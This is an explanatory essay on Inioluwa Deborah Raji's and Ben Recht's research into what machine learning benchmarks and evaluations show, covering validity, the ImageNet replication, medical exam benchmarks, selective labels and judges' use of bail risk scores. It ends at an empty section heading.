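# Inioluwa Deborah Raji's research with Ben Recht on what machine learning evaluations show

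## The research question and the people behind it

Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people test machine learning systems and what conclusions those tests support. Machine learning is the practice of building programs that use past examples to make predictions, such as whether a patient will fall ill or which word comes next in a text. Researchers usually judge these programs on a benchmark, a fixed dataset with a scoring rule for comparing models. Hospitals, courts and banks then use the programs on people whose records were not in the dataset, under conditions the researchers did not choose. Raji's doctoral research, advised by Benjamin Recht, concerns how far benchmark results hold under those conditions. In the abstract of her January 2025 University of Toronto talk, *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm*, she phrased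 the question as "What does it mean for machine learning to work?"

In a longer version on her homepage, Raji asks how engineering choices, including the choice of data and evaluation, affect what a model does after deployment, and how different groups of people read and use measurements of its performance. She also asks what this means for product liability, consumer protection and other forms of legal accountability.

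### Raji and Recht

Raji came to the question through audits, which are independent tests of systems already in use. A study called Gender Shades had measured how often commercial face-analysis software misjudged the gender of people with lighter and darker skin, and had named the companies. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini looked at what the companies did next. Within seven months of the first audit, IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had all released updates, and the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The timing is consistent with the publicity having prompted the updates, but the companies might have made them anyway. The audits also showed that software can be fairly accurate overall and still perform very poorly for one group.

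Raji began her doctorate in 2021, according to her curriculum vitae. The year before, she worked at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, on ways for people to report harm from algorithms. She returned to that subject in her papers with Recht.

Recht has done machine learning research for nearly 25 years and wrote the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In his *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), he credits a benchmark competition, the ImageNet contest in labelling photographs, with the field's turn to neural networks. He does not share the common view that such competitions are a bad habit. He also writes that "Machine learning as a discipline has no foundation beyond evaluation." If he is right, any weakness in how researchers evaluate also weakens everything they claim.

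In spring 2025, Raji and Recht co-taught a Berkeley course, "Machine Learning Evaluation", for master's and doctoral students in computer science, statistics and engineering. Raji wrote the syllabus and teaching materials, ran the grading and lectured about once a week. The definition of evaluation they both now use comes from this course.

Raji's curriculum vitae lists 2026 as the expected year of her PhD. Two notices of talks from that spring, the University of Chicago's *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm* (2026) in March and MIT EECS's *EECS Special Seminar* in April, describe her as still completing it. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses that a database website reposted in June, does not include her, but it may be incomplete. There is no public sign so far that she has filed the thesis, or of its title or chapters, so any account of her doctoral research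 has to rest on the papers.

### Who wrote which papers

Recht co-wrote only some of the papers. He and Raji were both co-authors on two 2025 papers about collecting reports from people affected by a system, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* and the position paper *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Jessica Dai, also at Berkeley, is the first author of both.

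The third paper that Raji and Recht share, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), argues that introducing an automated decision system amounts to a change of policy. Such systems are software whose predictions inform or make an institution's decisions about people. The working paper grew out of a five-day workshop in Banff, Canada, which Raji helped to organise. It is a much larger collaboration than the first two, with 35 authors on a list they still call provisional. Lydia Liu, Raji and Angela Zhou contributed equally and come first, and Recht is one of the other 32. It seems safest to read the paper as the first three authors' framework, with Recht's endorsement, since the byline doesn't show what he contributed.

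Raji and Recht came to the study of machine learning evaluations separately, and much of what looks like a joint programme is separate work, though they have written a few papers together. In 2021 Raji published critiques of benchmarks without Recht, including one with Emily Bender, Amandalynne Paullada, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, and another with Thomas Liao, Rohan Taori and Ludwig Schmidt. Recht had already run experiments on benchmarks without her. Raji also wrote *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), on experiments in which judges receive algorithmic advice, with Lydia Liu and without Recht.

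### Training data, test data and accuracy

Nearly all the work above criticizes or builds on one procedure. Moritz Hardt describes it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) as a single trick of splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set.

Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who will need a lot of care over the coming year, so that a nurse can visit them at home. It has 1,000 old records, and it marks a patient as "high need" if treatment in the following year cost more than $20,000. The developers give 800 records to a learning program, which looks for patterns that connect a patient's age, diagnoses and earlier visits with that mark. They hold back the other 200 for testing, because a program that had only memorised the 800 records would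 get every one of them right and still be useless for new patients.

The developers then run the finished model on the 200 held-back patients, 20 of whom turned out to be high need, and count:

| | High need | Not high need |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 12 | 10 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 8 | 170 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here (12 + 170) ÷ 200, or 91%. A rule that never flags anybody would score 90%, because it gets the 180 ordinary patients right. The model makes only two more correct predictions than that rule, but it finds 12 of the 20 high-need patients the hospital was looking for, while the rule finds none. The model's sensitivity, the share of high-need patients it catches, is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. Of the 22 patients it flags, 12 are high need, or about 55%. The data don't determine which of these measures the hospital should care about.

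### Evaluation as a gap between expectation and behaviour

That choice depends on what the hospital originally expected, and the 2025 course's definition of evaluation starts from such expectations. Raji and Recht adapted the definition from Peter Rossi, a sociologist who worked on evaluating social programmes. As Liu and colleagues put it, evaluating a system means measuring how far its behaviour departs from what people have said they expect of it.

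Both halves of the definition require work that people can skip when they use a benchmark. Somebody has to state the expectation. If the hospital said beforehand that the model should catch 80% of high-need patients, the test shows a shortfall of 20 percentage points. If it said that home visits should keep people out of the emergency room, the table above doesn't measure that, and wouldn't even if the model were more accurate. Liu and colleagues therefore treat benchmark results as partial evidence about an automated decision system.

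Recht has doubts about where the definition leads. In *Benchmarking Culture* he argues that an evaluation has to be expressed in numbers to look fair to all parties, and has to average over many cases to cover a variety of situations. Once the expectation is an average of numbers, people will optimise for it, and evaluation becomes statistical prediction again, which is what machine learning excels at. He expects that the real test of generative AI, at least, will be what people are willing to pay for.

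This is a persuasive description of how leaderboards came to dominate the field, but it seems too strong as a claim about what must happen, because evaluators don't have to use averages. A hospital can ask its nurses which patients the model missed and why, and it can learn something from a single bad case that no average would contain. Raji takes this approach in her abstract for MIT EECS, which proposes supplementing benchmarks with incident reports, simulations of the workflow around a system, and pilot experiments. Pilot experiments do produce averages, so she has not left Recht's loop altogether, but these averages measure what happened to people, which is a different thing to optimise.

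### Internal, external and construct validity

Validity is how well the evidence from an evaluation supports a conclusion drawn from it. It depends on both the test and the conclusion, so the same 91% can be good evidence for one statement and worthless for another. The hospital's model could go wrong in three places.

A result is internally valid if it holds within the test itself, free of errors, leaks and unfair comparisons. Suppose the 1,000 records are hospital stays and some people stayed more than once. A random split could put a woman's March stay in the training set and her June stay in the test set. The model can then do well by recognising her, and the 91% overstates how well it does with strangers. Splitting by person fixes this. Reusing the test set causes a subtler leak. Suppose the developers try 100 versions of the model, each of which would be right 90% of the time in the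 long run, and report the best score. With only 200 test patients, luck moves each score by about two percentage points in either direction, so if the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best would score around 95%. Real versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but it always inflates the reported score.

Even if the hospital has avoided all these problems and the 91% is sound, the result may not carry over to other data, people and settings, such as a rural hospital with older patients and different billing habits. Whether it does is called external validity. Liu and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When outside researchers tested it, the program missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised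 patients. Failures like this are common enough to worry about, but they are not universal. Liu and colleagues also mention another sepsis warning system that did carry over to a second location, so a buyer can only find out whether a system will work by testing it locally.

Sometimes people are missing from the data because of earlier decisions. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it granted the loan. Liu and colleagues write the error the bank can calculate as E[(Y − μ(X))² | Z = 1], where Y is the outcome, μ(X) is the model's prediction from a person's data X, and Z = 1 marks the people whose outcomes the bank observed. The bank wants the error over all applicants, E[(Y − μ(X))²]. The two errors can differ a great deal, since the bank refused the other applicants because of how they differed from those it accepted.

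Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality that people say it measures. The hospital wanted to find patients with high needs but used their costs to identify them. Cost is a poor proxy outcome, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Liu and colleagues retell the case of a widely used algorithm for enrolling patients in extra care, which looked equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when evaluators checked it against costs. Black patients with the same needs typically incurred lower costs because they faced more barriers to getting care. When researchers checked the algorithm against more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities. The working paper discusses such faulty labels alongside external validity, but the labels would still be faulty if the hospital tested the model on its own patients the following week,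 so it is better to treat construct validity and external validity separately.

This failure is the hardest to notice from inside, because the scores look fine. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion still holds with a different proxy, or under a range of assumptions about how the proxy relates to the real target. A hospital could also pay for proper assessments of health needs, but courts have no such direct way to measure true criminal behaviour, which they approximate by re-arrest.

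The problem extends to language models. Raji co-authored *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. It describes construct validity as having measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon. In *Position* (2025), Alaa and colleagues compared popular medical benchmarks for language models with real clinical data and reported significant gaps in the benchmarks' construct validity.

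A model could pass on all three counts and still not benefit the hospital's patients, if the nurses ignored its flags or the visits did not help. It could also help most patients but fail a few in a way nobody thought to test. The research therefore addresses three questions: what a benchmark score measures, whether using the system improves outcomes for the people it concerns, and what those people can reveal once it is in use.

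## What a benchmark score supports

### The argument about general ability

One of Raji's 2021 critiques takes its title from a Sesame Street picture book. The Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, wanders through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, think machine learning has built museums of this kind. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks whose creators presented it as a test of general language understanding. The argument goes roughly like this:

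1. Researchers take high scores on a few benchmarks as progress towards a general ability, such as understanding images or language.
2. A general ability has to hold up across an open-ended range of situations. To stand for it, a test would have to sample that range systematically, guided by some theory of what the ability consists of.
3. A benchmark is a finite collection that particular people put together from material they could get, and the builders of these benchmarks did not sample in that way.
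4. So a high score shows competence on the collection, and the further step to general ability has no support.

Adding more data doesn't help, for the same reason that more rooms wouldn't complete the museum.

Most of the evidence is about how people built the two benchmarks. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. All the tasks they kept involve judging one sentence or a pair. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States.

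A benchmark's finite size matters less to the argument than the museum comparison suggests. A poll of 1,000 voters is also finite, but it can estimate the opinion of a whole country because the pollster can draw voters at random from a known population. Nobody has a list of everything that understanding language involves, so the argument depends on the claim about sampling, which holds better for GLUE than for ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that ImageNet's organisers at first drew the contest's 1,000 categories mostly at random from more than 5,000, using an established database of English words. This gave them a real sample of English vocabulary, but not of what people need to recognise.

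Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for narrow, well-described tasks, and would study broader abilities with purpose-built test suites, audits and close analysis of errors.

### How evaluations fail

Even a modest claim about a narrow task can be wrong. *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), which Raji wrote with Liao, Taori and other colleagues, reviews 107 papers that had re-examined evaluations in fields from computer vision to recommender systems, and classifies the failures. It distinguishes a learning problem, which is one dataset with one way of scoring, from a task, such as image classification, which people describe in words. Internal failures occur within the learning problem, while external failures occur when researchers extend a result from it to the task or to another dataset.

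One internal failure occurred in CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures, where about 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. When researchers removed the duplicates, models' measured performance fell by up to 14%. Unfair comparisons can do more damage. In recommender systems, an old method outperformed all the newer ones once researchers tuned it properly, so the progress suggested by the published scores had not occurred.

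The taxonomy's example of an external validity failure is a set of models trained to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They did well on the benchmark but poorly on new cases. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung, and the models had learned to detect the drain. When researchers filtered out those images, performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant subsets. This seems just as much a failure of construct validity, since models could score well by detecting patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed.

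Liao and colleagues report little or no overfitting to test sets on ImageNet, several other well-known benchmarks and more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Textbooks predict much more, because researchers had compared models on the same public test sets for a decade, which should have produced models that fit those particular examples and little else.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Part of that evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which Raji did not co-author. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, and a footnote adds that "Ben did none of the work". The footnote may be a joke, but it is a reason not to credit Recht personally with the experiment.

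The team went back to Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet had used, and collected pictures from a similar period. They gave crowdworkers close to the original instructions, asked at least ten of them whether each picture showed the category in question, and assembled 10,000 new test images. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed:

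| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The models at the top did swap places, but less than half a point had separated them to begin with. A straight line summarises the whole set well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

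A model that scored 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would get about 68.6%. So a ten-point gain on the old test corresponds to a gain of about 11 points on the new one.

This slope is the main evidence against overfitting. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are its error rates over the populations of images from which those sets were drawn. The last bracket is random sampling error, which with 10,000 images is only about one point either way. The first bracket is what a model gains by fitting the old test set. Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, although they had benefited from more rounds of tuning, which is evidence against that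 gain driving the scores. The authors concede that reuse of the old test set might have added the same fixed amount to every model's loss of accuracy, which they could not have detected from their data.

That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two populations of images. The team built three versions of the new test set, all correctly labelled, which differed in how often crowdworkers had picked the images. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions, and on the one with the most often picked images, the models scored about two points higher than on the original test.

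Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that much of the drop came from the matching. Ten or so workers give a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is, so some pictures looked easier than they were. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, so the models were less brittle than they had looked. But a careful team trying to copy a test had accidentally made a noticeably harder one, so an absolute score of 83% supports few conclusions.

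### Why shared tests speed up research

If a benchmark ranks models reliably, it can guide research even when its scores mean little by themselves. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes AI's recent rapid progress to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can run, and competing on a public challenge with an agreed score. With all three, a researcher can hear of a result, rerun it within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score changes. He argues that fields with only two of these practices progress more slowly.

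Donoho says these practices could have produced striking progress even if deep learning had never taken off. That is hard to test because, as he acknowledges, spending on computers and staff was also enormous that decade. The more modest claim, that easy and fair comparison lets good ideas spread, is convincing. It doesn't conflict with Raji's critique, since a test can show which of two methods is better without measuring general ability.

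In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the standard complaints about benchmarks but argues that their rankings of models still carry over reliably to other settings. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* by building a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. They trained the key architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence, but it covers only six methods, each a clear advance when it appeared, and methods closer in performance might not have kept their order. Rankings also don't carry over to every task. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on chest X-rays.

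Hardt thinks rankings are less reliable for language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another, and a worse model can score higher as a result. He proposes giving every model the same preparation before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this proposal. Models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and MathQA, but the rankings became much more consistent once each model had been trained on the task. On leaderboards that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order of the strongest ones.

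### From the best model to a usable one

Even if the ranking is stable, a hospital choosing software still has to decide whether the top model is good enough to use, and for what. Freiesleben and Zezulka lay out the extra premises that each kind of conclusion needs. Inferring how a model would do on more data of the same kind requires test examples that are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous. Inferring how it would do on other benchmarks requires performance that is robust across datasets and scoring methods. Inferring skill at the task itself requires a dataset and a score that capture what the task involves. A decision to use the model also requires a rule for acting on its predictions that reflects the good and bad consequences, treats groups fairly and avoids harmful effects on the wider system. On their reading of the evidence, ImageNet results support conclusions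 about how models rank on other image benchmarks but not about their absolute scores, and rankings are enough to track engineering progress.

The hospital from the previous section shows why an accuracy ranking cannot settle which model to use. Its model scored 91% but found only 12 of the 20 high-need patients. A second model might find 16 of them and wrongly flag 25 of the other 180. Its accuracy would be (16 + 155) ÷ 200, or 85.5%, lower than that of the first model and even of the rule that never flags anybody. But if the hospital wants to reach 80% of high-need patients and can make 41 home visits, only the second model meets the requirement. Even if a test on another thousand patients confirmed the accuracy ranking, the hospital would still be wrong to choose the higher-ranked model.

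A model's level of accuracy matters too, because a ranking doesn't show whether the model is accurate enough for a given use. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's remark that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone planning to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more.

### Medical exams as a test of medical skill

Raji has pressed this argument hardest in medicine, where developers often test language models on exam questions for doctors. She and her colleagues objected to the practice in *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to a summary in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argue that exam questions miss the judgement complicated patients require, cannot test different kinds of clinical work, and leave out what nurses and other staff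 know. Raji told Science News that the multiple-choice questions don't indicate actual performance even for real doctors. That may be too strong, since medical educators compare exam scores with doctors' later careers.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, with Raji among the co-authors, made a comparison of that kind for models. They took MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and matched each question to ten patients at a large academic hospital whose doctors had written the answer, a drug or a diagnosis, into their notes. They then measured how often a model that had answered the exam question correctly also got the matching patients right:

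α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA)

If exam knowledge carried over perfectly, α would be close to 1. Four of the seven models in their table did as follows:

| Model | MedQA | Patient records | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 0.29 |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 0.56 |

For GPT-4, α is almost the same as its overall accuracy on the records, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting whether it would get a similar patient right. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between exam accuracy and accuracy on the records is about zero.

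The experiment has obvious weaknesses, and Alaa and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. The exam is multiple choice, unlike the records, and two cases with the same answer can require quite different reasoning. The models are also all old by now. A much larger comparison had results more favorable to exams. Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.59 between benchmark scores and clinical performance. That is probably the better estimate, and it means exam scores give some information about which model to prefer. But benchmark scores correlated more closely with each other than with clinical performance, so some of what the benchmarks measure in common has little to do with patients.

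The difference in level persists in newer models. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports on BRIDGE, a benchmark of tasks drawn from health records, case reports and consultations. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8%. The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure lost skill, but a 92 on an exam doesn't mean a model is 92% ready for the clinic.

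Critics who dismiss an exam as unrepresentative when a tool does well should consider whether they would also dismiss it if the tool did badly. Kucharski raises this question in *Benchmark bickering* about OpenEvidence, a medical AI company that announced a perfect score on the licensing exam in 2025. It can be fair to treat the two results differently, because a tool that lacks basic knowledge will probably struggle with patients, but one that has it may struggle too. Bad scores can also mislead. Kucharski quotes researchers who found that how often a tool underestimated the urgency of people's need for care depended heavily on the format of the test.

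None of these tests includes the person using the model. Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. In the first, 50 doctors averaged 74% on diagnosis without it and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the second, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, and access to GPT-4 raised their score from 35.7% to 43.0%, close to its solo score of 43.7%. GPT-4 therefore helped doctors much more in the second trial, even though it scored far higher alone in the first.

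The gap can be even wider for the general public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. The written scenarios in all these studies are tidier than real illness, but they show that a model's score doesn't measure how well people do when they use it.

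### Faults in an institution's own records

Testing on real records from the place that will use the model avoids the problem of artificial exam questions. But the records have faults of their own, and two of them can remain even when the test set is very large.

Label bias arises when the recorded answer is systematically wrong for some people, as with the care-management algorithm that looked fair when evaluators checked it against costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that, at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A more accurate cost model could not have fixed this, because it would have reproduced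 the difference in spending more closely.

The other fault, selective labels, is the lending problem from the previous section, where the bank sees outcomes only for the people it approved. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and finds that the model's predictions were wrong for 30 of them, or 5%. The model's error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3% (30 errors), if it is right about all of the other 400, to 43% (430 errors), if it is wrong about all of them. A hundred times as many applicants with the same approval rate would leave the range just as wide.

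To narrow the range, the bank needs either an assumption about the people it refused or some new outcomes. It could lend to 40 of the 400, chosen at random. If the model turned out wrong about 8 of them, or 20%, the best estimate would be 80 errors among the 400 and an overall error rate of 11%, with a sampling margin of roughly 6% to 16%. That range is still wide, but much narrower than 3% to 43%. The bank would make some bad loans this way, and a court could hardly release defendants at random to get a better estimate.

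### The test from mathematics

AI results in mathematics since these critiques appeared are a hard case for them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* AI also solved problems that were not in any benchmark. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By December, the LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

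This concedes a lot to benchmarks. People who extrapolated from the score predicted what was coming better than a sceptic in 2025, who could reasonably have suspected that a rising score would reflect practice on questions with known answers and mean little for research. The outcome also counts against any reading of Raji's 2021 argument on which we can learn nothing about a broad ability from a finite test.

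The argument as stated holds because the support for its broad conclusion came largely from outside the test. Solving open problems made the high score believable as a measure of mathematical skill. Mathematics also satisfies most of the premises that fail elsewhere. Solving a hard, clearly stated problem is much the same activity in a benchmark and in research, and a proof is right or wrong whoever reads it. Its correctness doesn't depend on how someone like a nurse acts on it, and no earlier decision has hidden the cases where it fails. Hospitals and banks have none of these advantages. For example, a model's ability to prove theorems would not show a bank whether the 400 people it turned away would have repaid.

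## Whether accurate predictions improve decisions

### The assumption that deployed systems work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that wide deployment of an AI product should require, at a minimum, adequate evidence that it works. Debates about AI in public services often focus on whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse, which in their view overlooks the earlier question of whether it does its job at all.

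Raji and her colleagues took a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them by cause. Some developers had attempted the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had made engineering mistakes. Idaho, for example, built a formula for limiting disability assistance from historical records after errors had forced it to discard two-thirds of them. Some systems failed only in use. Police in Las Vegas, for instance, ran unsuitable photographs through face recognition in almost half of their searches in one year. In a fourth group of cases, sellers had exaggerated what their products could do.

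The team selected cases in which systems had failed, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often systems fail. It does show that buyers can't assume a product works because it is on the market. The paper also dismisses fears of losing control of very capable AI as premature, because they depend on the systems working. That remark is dated now that models solve open problems in mathematics, but the argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on it.

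### From a prediction to an outcome

Liu and colleagues describe how a system that advises people affects outcomes. A model makes a prediction, a person considers it when making a decision, and the decision affects what happens to somebody. Because this process can fail at any step, an accurate prediction does not guarantee a better outcome.

The Epic Sepsis Model predicted poorly, missing two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Its false alarms can also affect how staff respond, because those who see too many stop paying attention. In a large pilot study, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

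Even when people act on a prediction, the action may not help. Wisconsin has a system that warns schools which pupils are likely to drop out, but an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. That is good evidence for the programme, but the trial tested predictions and advising together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed or what they would achieve without the advising.

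The evidence from medicine is mixed too. Liu and colleagues cite a sepsis system whose introduction coincided with lower mortality, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the hospital. Randomised trials can isolate the software's effect, and one survey found 41 of them for machine learning in healthcare. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 93% of those trials did not analyse the model's errors. When a trial without that analysis finds no benefit, it is hard to tell whether the model was wrong or the doctors didn't use it.

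Accurate predictions can also fail to improve decisions because most models predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that this doesn't show whom an intervention would help. Suppose a hospital's nurse has time to visit one of two patients. The first has a 60% chance of an emergency admission, which a visit would lower to 58%. The second has a 30% chance, which a visit would lower to 15%. If the nurse visited the patient with the higher risk score, even a perfectly accurate model would lead her to the first patient, whose risk would fall by only 2 percentage points.

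So the quantity to measure is an average treatment effect, the mean difference in a result between having the system and not having it:

average treatment effect = E[D(1) − D(0)]

Here D(1) is the decision someone would make with the system's advice, and D(0) is the decision they would make in the same case without it. Replacing D with an outcome, such as whether a patient survives, gives the effect on outcomes. Nobody can observe the same case both with and without advice, but if chance determines which cases come with advice, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so the difference in their average decisions or outcomes estimates the effect.

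### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial on judges' bail decisions, using the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

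In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge the scores only for even-numbered cases. An interim analysis covered 1,891 people at their first arrest in the study. The judge saw scores for 948 of them, and 705 of those got a signature bond. Of the other 943, 705 also got one. On average, the scores made almost no difference to the decisions.

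That conclusion holds only if showing a score in one case doesn't change the decision in another, an assumption statisticians call no interference. The trial's researchers thought it was reasonable because they had left out repeat arrests, so no defendant's earlier case could influence a later one. But the same judge still decided all the cases.

### How the design can change the judge

Raji and Lydia Liu's paper is about this connection. Earlier research mostly treated a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait. Raji and Liu argue that it can depend on what the judge has seen so far, and therefore on the experimenters' choices. They model three possibilities.

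Under the first, exposure, a judge who sees scores more often relies on them more. People like to apply one consistent procedure, so a judge who gets a score in only half of the cases may prefer to do without it altogether. In the model, when a case comes with a score and the judge disagrees with the recommendation, the judge follows it with probability

J = b + a × (share of earlier cases with scores)

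where b is a baseline and a is the strength of the exposure effect. Let ρ be the difference between how often the algorithm recommends detention and how often the judge would choose it alone. If the algorithm would detain 40% of defendants and the judge 20%, ρ is 0.2. The effect of showing a score is then ρ × J.

Now compare two experiments with two identical judges and the same cases. In one, each judge sees scores in half of their cases. In the other, one judge always sees scores and the other never does. With b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, the results are:

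| Design | Probability of following the score | Measured effect on detention |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge sees scores in half of cases | 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| One judge sees all scores, the other none | 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

In general the gap is ρ(b + a) − ρ(b + a/2), which simplifies to aρ/2. It grows with the judge's sensitivity to exposure and with the difference between the algorithm's recommendations and what the judge would decide without them.

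Both numbers are correct. The first is the effect of giving judges scores half the time, and the second is the effect of giving them scores all the time. A court deciding whether to adopt the system wants the second. The difference mattered in Dane County because the county switched from the first policy to the second, although its trial had measured only the first. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

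The second possibility, limited capacity, has the opposite effect. A judge may be able to act on only so many warnings and may start to discount them as they pile up. In this case, J = b − a × (share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a high-risk score). If γ is the proportion of defendants the algorithm rates as high risk, the gap between the designs becomes −aργ/2. With b = 0.5, a = 0.4, ρ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, showing scores in half of the cases gives an effect of 0.08, and showing them in all cases gives 0.06. The ordinary trial would then overstate the system's influence once adopted.

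Low trust works the same way, except that the judge discounts the scores after seeing them turn out wrong. The gap is −aρθ/2, where θ is the algorithm's error rate. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this model fits bail decisions poorly, because a judge doesn't learn how one defendant behaved before deciding the next case, and never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. It fits medicine better, since a doctor often finds out soon enough whether a patient had sepsis.

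One judge could have all three tendencies. Since they bias the estimate in different directions, the theory doesn't predict whether the estimate from a trial like Dane County's will be too low or too high. It does show that the no-interference assumption fails if a judge's responsiveness depends on earlier cases and the judge sometimes disagrees with the algorithm.

### What the simulations add

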